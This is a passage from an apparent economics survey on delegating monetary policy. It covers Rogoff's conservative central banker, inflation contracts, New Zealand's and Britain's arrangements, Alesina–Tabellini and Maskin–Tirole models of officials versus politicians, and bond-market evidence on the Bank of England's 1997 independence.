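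Persson and Tabellini reach a similar result by asking which contract is best when its terms cannot depend on shocks to the economy's normal output, which wage-setters can see. If those shocks vary enough, the best contract adds a penalty on the square of inflation's distance from a target. In the running example, adding sπ² to the official's loss has the same effect on the response to shocks as reducing the weight on output from λ to λ/(1 + s). A penalty of about 1.08π² would make an official who shares the public's weight respond to shocks like one with a λ_B of 0.48. A government can therefore write Rogoff's bias into the contract instead of looking for someone who has it by temperament.

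Svensson also finds a role for the conservative banker when unemployment stays high for a long time after a shock. The temptation to inflate then depends on how high unemployment is, so a constant target removes only the average excess inflation. A target that moves with unemployment removes the rest but leaves inflation too variable. Giving that moving target to a banker who puts more weight on stable inflation than society does achieves the best outcome.

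The correction may even have to raise inflation instead of lowering it. When interest rates are already at zero, a central bank would like people to expect more inflation so that borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms. Persson and Tabellini show that a bank acting with discretion neglects this benefit and may produce too little inflation on average, in which case the right contract rewards inflation. If interest rates are stuck at zero a quarter of the time and the best inflation rate is 2 percent, their rough calculation gives a target of about 2.5 percent for the rest of the time, whereas Svensson argued for a target below the best rate. A banker appointed for a lasting dislike of inflation would be biased the wrong way here, and changing that banker's convictions would be harder than revising a target.

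### Whether central bankers feel the temptation

Another objection applies to every remedy so far. In his *Distinguished Lecture on Economics in Government* (1997), given after he had served on the Federal Reserve Board, Alan Blinder argues that central bankers do not try to push output above its sustainable level. Chortareas and Miller summarise the complaint, which McCallum shares, as being that the models make central bankers less rational than the wage-setters who anticipate their actions. McCallum adds that a central bank can respond flexibly to recessions without creating too much money on average, and so can avoid excess inflation.

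In the running example, Blinder's central banker has the public's weight on output but aims for y = 0 instead of y = 1. Average inflation is then zero, the banker responds to shocks as the public wants, and the expected loss is 3.00 without any contract. Adding Walsh's penalty of 2 would push average inflation down to −1 and raise the loss to 4.00, the same loss as leaving a real temptation uncorrected. The best conservative from the previous section would bring a loss of 3.19 if that banker also aimed for y = 0.

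This central banker is also biased in the sense used here, since the public would like output to be higher. The bias now lies in the official's aim for output, and professional caution may be enough to produce it. But Blinder's experience is of appointed officials at a central bank that was already independent, so it is weak evidence about elected governments or officials whom those governments can instruct. It is therefore better evidence against the need for an unusually strict appointee than against delegation. Persson and Tabellini accept that central banks may have learned not to aim for very high output, though they also note Afrouzi and colleagues' argument that political pressure for inflation could return.

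### New Zealand's target agreements

New Zealand came closest to employing a central banker under a contract of this kind. Both major parties supported its Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which took effect in February 1990. Under the previous law, the bank was supposed to promote growth, trade, full employment and stable prices all at once. The new law made stable prices the objective of monetary policy and made the Governor personally responsible for achieving it.

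The Governor and the Finance Minister had to agree on a target in writing and publish it. Don Brash and David Caygill signed the first agreement in March 1990, with a range of 0 to 2 percent. According to Walsh, the agreements also listed supply-side events that could justify missing the target: changes in import and export prices, changes in indirect taxes and government levies, natural disasters, and livestock disease. Otherwise the Governor was free to set policy, and failure could lead to dismissal.

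This differs from the theory in some ways. No Governor paid a fixed amount for each point of inflation. Svensson's official is expected to exceed the target, whereas a Governor might lose the job for exceeding the range. The listed exceptions also bring back some of the difficulties of writing a detailed rule, although they cover only a few kinds of shock.

If wage-setters had fully believed in the contract, expected inflation should have fallen as soon as the contract took effect. Walsh reports that expected inflation in surveys fell only after actual inflation did. One test rejects the credibility of the target until the middle of 1992, when the bank had already kept inflation in the range for more than six months. The economist Michael Hutchison found more encouraging evidence by comparing the public's expectations with the bank's forecasts. The gap between them shrank after the Act, and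 inflation fell faster than even the bank had predicted. So people may have believed the bank and still been surprised by how quickly inflation fell.

By 1995 the bank was forecasting that consumer price inflation would exceed 3 percent, while maintaining that its own measure of underlying inflation would peak at 1.9 percent, just inside the range. An official whose job depends on an inflation figure has a strong interest in how it is calculated, and Walsh took the difference between the two forecasts as a sign that the bank could get around the Act's careful provisions.

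Delays make an inflation target harder to use for judging a central bank. Svensson points out in his 1996 paper that policy takes roughly one and a half to two years to affect inflation, so the bank can blame a missed target on whatever happened in between. He proposes judging the bank by whether its inflation forecast for two years ahead matches the target. This gives quicker feedback, but the bank is then judged by a forecast it makes itself.

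Since 2019 New Zealand has held a committee responsible instead of the Governor alone. Britain's finance minister gives the Bank of England's committee a 2 percent target in a letter every year, and the bank must explain any miss of more than 1 percentage point in a public letter. Laséen, Nessén and Söderström (2025) report in *The quest for nominal stability* the view of Donald Kohn, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, that accountability in practice depends less on contract design than on public hearings, appointments and outside reviews. These may still work as penalties if officials care enough about their reputations, but nobody can set the penalty at exactly 2 per point.

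These countries kept mainly the division of labour from the contract approach. In Debelle and Fischer's terms, the central bank has instrument independence (the freedom to choose the means) but little goal independence (the freedom to choose the aim). Walsh gives a reason for withholding goal independence. The same logic that leads the public to appoint someone stricter than itself would lead that person to prefer someone stricter still, and so on until the banker puts no weight on employment, however much the public cares about it.

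## When elected politicians should decide and when independent officials should

Rogoff, Walsh and Svensson disagree about what sort of official should run monetary policy, but all three would take it away from elected politicians because of time inconsistency. Tax policy has the same problem. A government that promises low taxes on factories has good reason to raise them once firms have built the factories. Yet hardly any country lets an independent agency set its taxes. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, published in two parts in 2007 and 2008, Alesina and Tabellini look for more general criteria for which tasks should go to politicians and which to officials.

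Alesina and Tabellini distinguish politicians from officials by what each hopes to gain. A politician wants to win the next election. An official wants to look competent to peers and future employers, a motive that economists call career concerns. Neither has policy preferences of their own. Alesina and Tabellini also assume that people can see how well a policy turned out but cannot write an enforceable contract about it. If people could write such a contract, an official with the ideal one would always do better than a politician.

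### How hard each of them works

The 2007 paper considers a single task. How well it turns out is

x = θ + a + u

where θ is the policymaker's ability, a is effort and u is luck. Ability and luck both follow bell curves. Everyone sees x, but nobody can tell how much of it came from each source, and policymakers choose their effort before they know their own ability. Suppose effort costs the policymaker a²/2. The best effort for society is then 1, where a little more would cost as much as it adds to the outcome. Let s be the standard deviation of ability, and let luck have a variance of 1.

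Observers judge the official by comparing x with what they expected from someone of average ability who made the usual effort. They put only part of any difference down to ability, since the rest may be luck. With bell curves that part is s²/(s² + 1), so one more unit of effort raises the official's perceived ability by this amount. The official works until the gain equals the cost of a further unit, which is a:

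a = s²/(s² + 1)

Observers can work this out too, so the effort doesn't fool them. But an official who slacked would look less able than they are.

Voters re-elect the politician if x is at least as good as they would expect from an average replacement. One more unit of effort raises the chance of clearing that threshold by the height of the bell curve for θ + u at its centre. The politician therefore chooses

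a = 1/√(2π(s² + 1))

where π is the number 3.14, not inflation.

| Standard deviation of ability | Official's effort | Politician's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

An official has more reason to work for a good result when ability varies widely, because the result then does more to raise people's opinion of the official. If everyone is about equally able, a good result hardly changes that opinion. A politician only has to clear the threshold for re-election and gains nothing from clearing it by a wide margin. When ability varies widely, differences in ability mostly decide the election, so the politician's effort makes little difference.

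Alesina and Tabellini conclude that officials should handle difficult, technical tasks, because these often require several abilities and people differ more in how well they do them. In their argument, officials have more to gain than politicians from appearing talented, though they are no more talented.

In the table, holding office and having a reputation for ability are worth the same. If office were worth five times as much, the politician's effort would be 0.89 even in the bottom row, more than the official's. The direction of change is more reliable than this comparison of effort levels, because wider differences in ability make the official work harder and the politician less hard whatever the rewards.

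Alesina and Tabellini also say that officials do better where ability matters more to the outcome. Their formulas support this only in part. If each unit of ability counts double in the bottom row, the official still makes more effort than the politician, but both make less than before. The official's effort falls from 0.80 to 0.47, because an extra unit of outcome now indicates less extra ability, and the politician's falls from 0.18 to 0.10.

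They find that luck makes both policymakers work less, and conclude that it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. But luck discourages the official more. If the standard deviation of ability is 1, the official's effort is 0.50 and the politician's 0.28. If the variance of luck then rises from 1 to 9, these fall to 0.10 and 0.13, so the politician works harder than the official. The case for the official may still hold, because professional peers assess officials while voters assess politicians, and on a technical task peers are better at telling skill from luck. Career concerns are therefore a weak motive where even experts cannot tell the two apart.

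### Criteria for more complicated tasks

In the 2008 paper, Alesina and Tabellini consider policies with several aims. They add the assumption that society must write an official's mission in advance and cannot provide for every change in circumstances. This resembles Rogoff's objection to detailed monetary rules, but here it is an argument against delegating to officials. The two papers together give the following criteria.

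| Feature of the task | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Policymakers' ability is very uncertain | Official |
| The public's wishes are uncertain or likely to change | Politician |
| Losers need compensation, or several policies must fit together | Politician |
| Time inconsistency is a problem | Official |
| Costs come early and benefits late | Official |
| A small group has a lot at stake, and the courts are strong | Official |
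| The policy divides benefits among voters | Official if a fair rule is enforceable, otherwise often a politician |

**Changing wishes.** Suppose there are two possible aims, and voters will turn out to care about only one. Society has to assign the official an aim in advance, so it chooses the one voters are more likely to want. If voters turn out to want the other, the official still pursues the assigned aim, because peers will judge the work by that aim. The politician waits to see what voters want and pursues that.

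For example, if luck plays no part and ability has a standard deviation of 0.5, the official's effort is 1 and the politician's is 0.80. If the official's mission has a 70 percent chance of being the right one, the official's useful effort averages 0.70, so voters do better with the politician. They should prefer the official only if that chance is above 80 percent, and the threshold is higher if they dislike risk.

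Alesina and Tabellini point out that if society instead told the official to pursue whatever voters turn out to want, and judged the work by an opinion poll, the official would become a politician. They think monetary policy suits an official because most people agree, and will probably go on agreeing, that it should control inflation with some room for stabilising output. Foreign policy is different because preferences can change, as Americans' did after September 11, 2001, an example they give in the 2004 version of their argument.

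A mixed arrangement like Britain's, in which officials have instrument independence but not goal independence, can avoid much of this problem because politicians can revise the mission as the public's wishes change. But the more often and precisely they revise it, the closer officials come to taking orders. If politicians can revise it after people have signed wage contracts, time inconsistency also returns.

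**Side effects and compensation.** Many policies help one group at another's expense, and nobody knows in advance which group will lose. Alesina and Tabellini model this with two tasks, each of which benefits a different group of voters. Effort on one task also harms the other group, but which task is harmful becomes clear only later. The official's mission is to maximize the total benefit. If each unit of effort on the harmful task reduces the other group's benefit by 0.4, the official puts 1 unit of effort into the harmless task and 0.6 into the harmful one. This is efficient, but the official does not compensate the group that is harmed.

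The politician in this model needs both groups' votes and so uses transfers to share the gains and losses between them. For example, a badly needed highway may harm the owners of nearby property. An official may build the better highway, but a politician can combine the project with compensation for the owners. But the politician works less hard, because failure at either task can lose the election however well the other goes.

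The official takes side effects fully into account as long as they fall within the mission, so side effects alone do not favour the politician here. Politicians have the advantage when someone must compensate the losers, or when the side effects fall outside the official's mission.

The 2004 version includes a model of time inconsistency in which the official does not need to dislike inflation personally. Voters want effort against both inflation and unemployment, but fighting inflation harder than people expected raises unemployment. Once people have formed their expectations, each unit of effort against inflation brings voters one unit of benefit and one unit of harm through higher unemployment. A politician in charge of both tasks therefore makes no effort against inflation. People expect this, so the neglect doesn't reduce unemployment either.

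An official whose mission covers only inflation ignores how their decisions affect unemployment. If ability is the same as in the last numerical example, a politician in charge of both tasks makes an effort of 0.40 against unemployment and none against inflation. If an official takes over inflation, the official's effort is 1, and the politician's effort against unemployment rises to 0.80 because the election now depends only on that task.

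Alesina and Tabellini describe this conclusion as essentially Rogoff's. The bias is now in the official's job description rather than the official's character, somewhat as in Svensson's low inflation target. But their model has no supply shocks, so it leaves out the main objection to an official who looks only at inflation.

Politicians have more reason to be short-sighted than independent officials, who often serve longer and whose peers may still blame them for a short-sighted policy years later. By then voters may have forgotten the policy or be choosing on other issues. The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found that electricity prices are lower in American states that elect their utility regulators than in states that appoint them. Alesina and Tabellini cite this finding and suggest that the low prices probably reduce investment. The finding fits their argument, but prices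 could also be lower because elected regulators stand up to the companies better.

**Vested interests.** A small organised group can bribe either kind of policymaker, but it can legally offer campaign contributions only to a politician. Suppose effort costs are as before, and the group values each unit of effort on its behalf at 2, while the public values each unit on its behalf at 1. Bribing the official is then worthwhile only if the expected fine is below 1.5. If the group's valuation is 3, the limit rises to 4. Strong courts can therefore protect an official even from a group with a lot at stake, but they can't stop legal contributions to a politician. Where courts are weak, the official largely loses this advantage over the politician.

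An official can also be rewarded legally, with the offer of a well-paid job later. Alesina and Tabellini mention this "revolving door" only in a footnote, but it is a serious problem for their argument. Their official works hard to impress future employers. If those employers belong to the industry the official regulates, the same motive may lead the official to favour it.

### Who gets the benefits

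Some policies mainly decide who gets what. Alesina and Tabellini imagine three voters and a cake whose size depends on the policymaker's ability and effort. The politician needs two votes to be re-elected, and so gives half the cake to each of two voters and nothing to the third. Those two voters expect the same split again if they re-elect the politician. They don't know whom a challenger would favour, so they expect only a third of the cake on average if the challenger wins.

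This gives the politician an advantage unrelated to competence. If ability averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and luck plays no part, the politician's effort falls from 0.80 to 0.49 and the chance of re-election rises from 50 percent to about 84 percent.

Peers judge the official by the size of the whole cake, so the official's effort stays at 1 however the cake is divided. Voters care whether the official is "fair", meaning that society can trust the official to divide the cake equally when assigned that task. Voters who dislike risk are better off with a fair official than with a politician, because nobody can end up in a minority that gets nothing. An "unfair" official divides the cake arbitrarily, so these voters may prefer the politician, who at least has to include two of the three.

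In a 2005 draft, Alesina and Tabellini thought the unfair official was the more plausible case, because it is hard to write a precise instruction about redistribution. In their 2007 paper they are more hopeful and cite evidence from India, where an independent Finance Commission distributes revenue among the states by criteria such as poverty, and a Planning Commission that included politicians had a similar task. The economist Stuti Khemani found that the Finance Commission's transfers fitted the stated aims of fairness better. But its criteria already existed, so the comparison is weaker evidence of how officials would behave if nobody had agreed on what was fair.

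### What politicians choose to delegate

Politicians usually decide which tasks to give away, and they may not use these criteria. Alesina and Tabellini (2005), in *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, ask what politicians would delegate if they cared only about staying in office and doing so with little effort. (The same model works if politicians take private benefits at the public's expense instead of avoiding effort.)

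In the model, voters do not punish a politician for keeping a task that an official would do better, because they know that any challenger would also keep it. If voters are risk-neutral, the incumbent has a one-half chance of re-election however tasks are divided, so the politician can choose the division that requires the least effort or brings the most private benefit.

This generally leads to too little delegation. In the earlier example, a politician with one task makes an effort of 0.80. With two tasks that call for unrelated abilities, effort on each falls to 0.56, because voters have only one vote to judge both. If the tasks call for the same ability, it falls to 0.40, so politicians have a particular reason to keep similar tasks.

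Politicians also keep control of redistribution, because it helps them build a majority. Trade policy is worth keeping for them because competing industries will pay for favours. If only one powerful lobby cares about a policy, that lobby may keep nearly all the gains, so the politician has less to lose by letting an official decide.

Politicians have reason to hand risky tasks to officials. Voters who dislike risk tend to keep a politician whose ability they know, even one slightly below average, rather than elect an unknown challenger. Politicians can show their ability more clearly on safe tasks, because luck affects the results less. Delegating a risky task also lets them blame the official if it goes wrong. But they sometimes prefer to keep such a task because they can get away with less effort on it.

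Shifting blame sometimes helps the public. European politicians often complain publicly about European Commission constraints that they privately welcome, and some even suggest how the Commission should word its recommendations. But politicians can shift the blame only if they delegate completely. If they keep some control, voters still hold them responsible, and politicians lose this reason to delegate.

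The mixed arrangement may therefore be good for the public but unattractive to politicians, because setting the mission leaves them with part of the blame. Alesina and Tabellini use this reasoning to explain why governments rarely give independent agencies control over even narrow, technical parts of tax policy. Britain's inflation target shows that politicians sometimes accept the arrangement anyway.

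### Pandering when results arrive late

In Alesina and Tabellini's model, voters can see how well a policy served them before they vote. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), consider voters who may not find out in time. The policymakers in their model also have policy preferences, which may conflict with the public's. Maskin and Tirole call a policymaker accountable if he or she has to win re-election.

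In their model, a policymaker chooses between two actions in each of two periods. Voters think one action is probably right. The policymaker knows which is right but may want the other. Suppose the popular action is right 60 percent of the time, and 70 percent of potential policymakers want what is best for the public. An unaccountable official follows personal preference both times and so makes 1.4 right decisions out of two on average.

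An elected politician who cares more about staying in office than about the decision will pander by choosing the popular action even when it is wrong. Voters can't tell that it is wrong, so they re-elect the politician, who then follows personal preference in the second term.

| Who decides | Average number of right decisions out of two |
|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 1.20 |
| Unaccountable official | 1.40 |
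| Politician who mainly wants office, results late | 1.30 |
| Politician who mainly cares about the decision, results late | 1.44 |
| Politician who mainly wants office, results early | 1.70 |

When the results of a decision arrive late, the politician who mainly wants office does no better than a referendum in the first period and no better than an unaccountable official in the second. One of those alternatives is therefore always better than the politician. It is the referendum if voters' first guess is more reliable than officials' motives, and the unaccountable official if it is less reliable. If the popular action were right 90 percent of the time, a referendum would produce 1.8 right decisions on average over the two periods, compared with 1.6 for the pandering politician and 1.4 for the unaccountable official.

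The ranking reverses when voters are likely to see a decision's results before the election. If staying in office is worth twice as much to a politician as getting their way on the decision, and voters have a better-than-even chance of learning the truth in time, every politician makes the right choice in the first period, including those who privately want the wrong one. The desire for office, which causes pandering when voters are ignorant, then leads politicians to serve the public.

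Pandering also affects how much policymakers learn. If finding out which action is right takes effort, a politician who risks losing the job by acting on the answer has less reason to make that effort and more reason to spend money on opinion polls. Maskin and Tirole therefore agree with Alesina and Tabellini that unelected officials should usually handle technical decisions, though for a different reason. Maskin and Tirole also favour unaccountable officials where the majority's preferred policy is likely to greatly harm a minority.

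In *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, a later paper about public spending, Maskin and Tirole find that politicians run larger deficits than unaccountable officials if voters cannot see how spending affects the deficit. If voters can see the deficit but are unsure how inclined a politician is to spend, facing re-election may instead make the politician more careful.

Maskin and Tirole nevertheless conclude in the 2004 paper that elected politicians should make the most important decisions, such as whether to go to war. A politician facing such a decision may care more about getting it right, or being remembered for it, than about re-election. A politician with those priorities does not pander, and voters can use the decision to judge whether to re-elect them.

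This conclusion depends on later decisions mattering. When results are late and the politician does not pander, the politician's first decision is no better than an unaccountable official's, since both do what they want. The whole gain, from 1.40 to 1.44 in the example, comes from voting out some of the policymakers who have bad motives before the second decision. Elections offer much less protection if the first mistake does most of the damage.

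They also argue that unaccountable officials should have less discretion than politicians. Society should let an official depart from the existing policy only if the official's choices would be better on average. The standard is slightly lower for politicians, because their choices also help voters decide whom to keep in office.

### Officials without a policy bias

Alesina and Tabellini's case for delegation, unlike Rogoff's, does not depend on time inconsistency, because their official wants to do well at whatever mission society assigns. They note that their argument supports independent central banks even for people who share Blinder's doubts about the temptation to inflate. A government persuaded only by this argument would have no reason to appoint someone more averse to inflation than the public.

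In Maskin and Tirole's model, officials have their own preferences, and any difference from the public's is harmful. Voters do not know which officials differ, and the model has no wage-setters whose inflation expectations could fall because of the difference. Rogoff's case for bias depends on such expectations, so showing that officials should make a decision is not enough to show that they should be biased.

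Career concerns may still introduce a bias that nobody chose. Alesina and Tabellini assume that peers judge an official by how well the official carries out the assigned mission. One reason they give is that neglecting the mission would suggest a lack of integrity and hurt future job prospects. But peers can have strong views of their own about what good work is. A central banker who mainly wants the respect of people in finance who detest inflation may act as if he or she detests it too, regardless of the mission.

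The main evidence for the criteria is that they mostly fit what governments do. Officials run monetary policy, manage public debt and regulate utilities, while politicians keep foreign policy and most taxes. But Alesina and Tabellini's account of why politicians delegate predicts much the same pattern, because monetary policy is risky for politicians to control and taxes are useful for winning votes. The pattern therefore cannot show whether governments made central banks independent because this served the public or the politicians in office.

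## Why authority and not only advice

A government could keep control of interest rates and ask a strict central banker for advice. Whether that would be enough depends on why it wants the banker. If the banker knows things that the government does not, handing over the decision may be the best way to use that knowledge, and the bias is a drawback the government accepts. In Rogoff's argument, by contrast, the government wants the bias itself, because people expect less inflation when a stricter person is in charge.

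A government that only wants an expert's knowledge should pick the least biased expert it can find, and doesn't need to delegate if it can learn everything the expert knows. To get Rogoff's benefit, however, a government should look for a certain amount of bias and delegate even to someone who knows no more than it does.

### Why a biased expert's advice is vague

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the example of a treasury that sets the budget of a spending agency. The agency knows how well it can carry out a programme locally, but it wants a larger budget than the treasury does. It would exaggerate if the treasury believed whatever figure it gave, and exaggerate more if the treasury always subtracted a little. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a biased expert like this agency in effect reports only which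 of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose the best budget for the treasury is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agency knows where. The agency wants b more than that, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual budget and the one it wants. If b is 0.1, the agency can credibly send only two messages, "low" when the best budget is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The treasury then sets the budget at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. When the best budget is exactly 0.3, the agency wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it is indifferent. It prefers to say "low" when the best budget is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

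The average squared error within a range of length L is L²/12, so the treasury's expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. The "high" range is more than twice as wide as the "low" one because the treasury learns less from a claim that suits the agency.

The agency can send more messages when its bias is smaller. Three are possible if b is below 1/12, but none is credible if b is above 1/4. At 0.3, the treasury therefore ignores the agency and chooses 0.5, for a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. These figures are for the most informative exchange possible. The model also allows an outcome in which the treasury ignores all advice and the agency therefore says nothing useful.

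### When the expert should decide

If the treasury hands over the decision, the agency always sets the budget too high by its bias, b, and the treasury's loss is b², which is 0.010 when b is 0.1 and 0.090 when b is 0.3. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) concludes that delegation is better than advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to how much the person in charge doesn't know.

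| Arrangement | Loss with bias 0.1 | Loss with bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury decides after hearing the agency | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Treasury decides after a neutral mediator hears the agency | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| Agency decides freely | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Agency decides, up to a cap | 0.009 | 0.054 |

In this example, delegation produces a smaller loss than advice whenever advice would convey any information, and even when it would convey none, as long as the bias is below about 0.29. An agency with authority uses everything it knows, though its bias makes the decision slightly wrong. If it can only advise, it withholds most of the detail. As the bias shrinks, the loss from advice grows relative to the loss from delegation. It is about three times as large with a bias of 0.1 and about 33 times as large with a bias of 0.01 (0.0033 against 0.0001), although both losses are very small by that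 point.

The last row of the table comes from Jain and Roy's formula for an agency that can spend what it likes up to a limit. With a bias of 0.3, the best limit is 0.7. The agency spends what it wants when the best budget is below 0.4. Above that, it spends 0.7, the middle of the range from 0.4 to 1. Limited authority does better than keeping the decision, even though full authority does worse.

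The treasury has to set the limit in advance. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually makes the person in charge worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is probably because an expert who fears a veto shapes each proposal to get past it, so the proposal reveals less of what the expert knows. Lohmann's override avoids this problem because the government in that model sees the shock itself and doesn't need to learn about it from the banker.

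Dessein's result also depends on the kind of decision and on what the expert knows. *Accept or Reject* considers projects that someone must approve or turn down. For these projects, an uninformed person in charge gets the same outcome from advice as from delegation, because the decision requires only a recommendation to accept or reject.

*Informational control and organizational design* (Ivanov, 2010) finds that advice can be better than delegation if the person in charge can limit how precisely the expert knows the facts. Suppose the agency with a bias of 0.1 can find out only which quarter of the scale the best budget lies in. If it tells the truth, the budget will be 0.1 below what it wants. Claiming the next quarter up would raise the budget by 0.25, to 0.15 above what it wants, so the agency tells the truth. The treasury's loss is about 0.005, half the loss from delegating to a fully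 informed agency. This is hard to apply to a central bank, because its research is much of the reason for consulting it.

### A temptation that advice cannot remove

In the running example so far, whoever sets inflation can see the supply shock. Suppose instead that the central bank can see it but politicians cannot.

| Who sets inflation | Knowledge of the shock | Public's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
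| Politician without advice | None | 6.00 |
| Politician with perfect advice | Full | 4.00 |
| Official who shares the public's weight on output | Full | 4.00 |
| Best conservative central banker | Full | 3.47 |

Perfect advice is worth 2.00 to the public, but it doesn't affect the politician's temptation to inflate. Wage-setters still expect inflation of 1, so the loss stays at 4.00 whoever gives the advice. Explaining time inconsistency to the politician wouldn't change the result, because the politician in the model already understands it.

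Handing the decision to an official who shares the public's weight does not help either, because that official feels the same temptation. The loss falls to 3.47 only when someone stricter has the power to decide and wage-setters know it.

Strictness is a handicap in an adviser. A strict banker who alone sees the shock wants less inflation than the politician would choose, and so has a reason to describe the economy as stronger than it is. The politician will discount the advice, and the loss may be above 4.00. The same banker can therefore be a worse adviser but a better decision-maker than someone with the public's goals.

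However, some kinds of bias are useful in an adviser. In Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues' *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), experts share the goals of the person who appoints them but hold different opinions about the facts, and learning more takes effort. Suppose a president is 90 percent sure that a policy is right. An expert who is equally sure expects an investigation to raise the chance of a correct decision by only 10 percentage points, while one who is 60 percent sure expects it to add 40. If the effort is worthwhile only for a gain of more than 20 points, only the less certain expert will investigate.

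In Ilinov and colleagues' fuller model, experts also choose what to investigate, and having a different opinion from the president skews their decisions. The best choice is then an expert who leans the same way as the president but less strongly. In this model, choosing such an expert works equally well whether the expert decides or only makes a recommendation. The benefit in Rogoff's model, by contrast, requires a transfer of power because other people act on what they expect the decision to be before anyone makes it.

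### Britain before and after 1997

Britain tried both advice and authority within a few years. From October 1992 the government had a public inflation target, but the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister) set interest rates after discussing them with the Governor of the Bank of England. Hansard's *Bank of England Governor* records that in April 1994 the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament he would publish the minutes of these monthly meetings after a delay. Anyone could then see when he had rejected the Bank's advice.

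Clarke had already cut rates in February 1994 against the advice of the Governor, Eddie George, who warned that this risked higher inflation and a loss of credibility. The Independent's *Bank wins victory for openness* reported the disagreement from the first published minutes. In May 1995 Clarke refused George's request for a rate rise. Many people thought he was putting politics first, but later figures suggested that he had been right, as The Independent's *Inflation fears unfounded* acknowledged.

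George said in the Bank of England's *Monetary policy realities* (1995) that he and Clarke had the same aims and differed only narrowly in their judgement. Clarke thought it mattered that the decision was right, but that "it doesn't matter who the hell takes the decision". The Independent replied that the whole case for an independent central bank rests on believing that it does matter. Another Independent article, *The Threadneedle Street stitchup*, argued that by publishing the minutes Clarke had in effect already given the Bank the main responsibility for monetary policy. If either Clarke or this article was right, giving the Bank formal power should have made little difference to expected inflation.

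On May 6, 1997, five days after Labour won a general election, the new Chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. A committee of nine would decide by majority vote. The government would still choose the target and could override the Bank in "extreme circumstances". According to The Independent, Brown said people increasingly believed that short-term politics dominated interest rate decisions.

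### What happened to expected inflation

Economists can estimate expected inflation by comparing two kinds of British government bond. An ordinary bond pays fixed sums of money, while the payments on an index-linked bond rise with retail prices. If an ordinary bond yields 7.5 percent and a similar index-linked bond yields 3.5 percent on top of inflation, the two are equally attractive to investors who expect inflation of roughly 4 percent.

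*Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations* (Spiegel, 1998) applied this method to three pairs of bonds and compared the changes around the announcement with normal movements over the previous 120 days.

| Year in which the bonds mature | Expected inflation on May 2 | Expected inflation on May 6 | One-day change | Change from April 28 to May 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3.60% | 3.45% | −0.15 points | −0.39 points |
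| 2006 | 3.80% | 3.57% | −0.24 points | −0.55 points |
| 2016 | 3.85% | 3.51% | −0.34 points | −0.60 points |

May 2 and May 6 were consecutive trading days because of a holiday weekend. The one-day fall for the longest bonds was about ten times a typical daily movement. The two-week figure is a less reliable measure of the announcement's effect, because about a quarter of that fall came before the election result was known.

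Two later studies looked at the inflation that investors expected in particular future years, instead of the average over a bond's life. Beechey (2008), in *Lowering the Anchor*, found that expected inflation five to ten years ahead fell by about 0.35 points on the day and by nearly 0.60 within another two days. Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson (2010), in *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?*, found a one-day fall of 0.75 points for the year between nine and ten years ahead. These falls came before the Bank's committee had made any decisions.

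The inflation target alone had done much less. Gürkaynak and colleagues saw no noticeable fall when the government announced it in 1992, and Beechey found a fall of about 0.30 points that soon disappeared. But *Asset price reactions to RPI announcements* finds signs that credibility was improving during the years of published advice, though markets did not fully trust the arrangement.

Gürkaynak and colleagues also tested whether economic news changed the inflation that investors expected ten years ahead. If investors trust the target, this month's news should not change that expectation. In Britain, news changed it before 1997 but not afterwards. News also changed it in the United States between 1998 and 2005, when the Federal Reserve was independent but had no numerical target. So independence may work best with a clear target, although comparing so few countries cannot establish this.

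### Other explanations for the fall

The measure for the longest bonds moved by only about 0.01 points between May 1 and May 2, when Labour's election victory became known. This suggests that investors were not reacting to the election, although Spiegel admits that a delayed reaction is possible.

Brown raised interest rates by a quarter of a point in the same speech. Forecasters at Goldman Sachs had expected at least that much, so it was not a surprise. An unexpected rise should also have increased short-term real interest rates, but they hardly changed.

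Investors thought Labour more likely to join the euro, which required an independent central bank. Spiegel says they may therefore have partly expected the announcement, in which case the fall understates the effect of independence. But the announcement may also have made joining seem more likely, and one day's bond prices don't show how much of the fall came from that rather than from the Bank's new powers.

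Much of the three-day fall may reflect less uncertainty about inflation. Investors want extra yield for the risk that inflation will exceed their expectations, and Spiegel's method counts this premium as expected inflation. Beechey used a statistical model to separate the two, and attributed only about a third of the fall, or 0.2 points, to lower expected inflation and the rest to a smaller premium. The split depends on how quickly the model assumes that inflation returns to its average, which is hard to estimate from 15 years of data. A smaller premium is still consistent with Rogoff's argument, because in the running example, replacing a banker who shares the public's weight with the best conservative reduces the variance of inflation from 1.00 to 0.48.

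Giving the Bank power may have let it use its expertise more fully, as in Dessein's argument. That could explain some of the reduction in uncertainty, but it explains lower expected inflation ten years ahead less convincingly, because knowing more about current shocks does not remove a future Chancellor's temptation to inflate.

In *Independence Day for the "Old Lady"*, Chadha, Macmillan and Nolan (2007) found that medium- and long-term interest rates fell by about half a percentage point, which they say is consistent with policymakers having become much more averse to inflation. They suggest that granting independence is one of the clearest ways politicians can signal their own preferences. Investors may therefore have learned that Brown disliked inflation, rather than that he could no longer create it.

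Even on that reading, authority did something that advice had not, since only a government willing to lose control of interest rates would send such a signal. If the transfer of power itself lowered expected inflation, the improvement should survive under a government with other preferences for as long as the Bank keeps its power, but if investors were mainly judging Brown, it might not. Labour governed for the whole period after 1997 that these studies cover, so they cannot show which reading is right.

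## Whether independent central banks lowered inflation, and why

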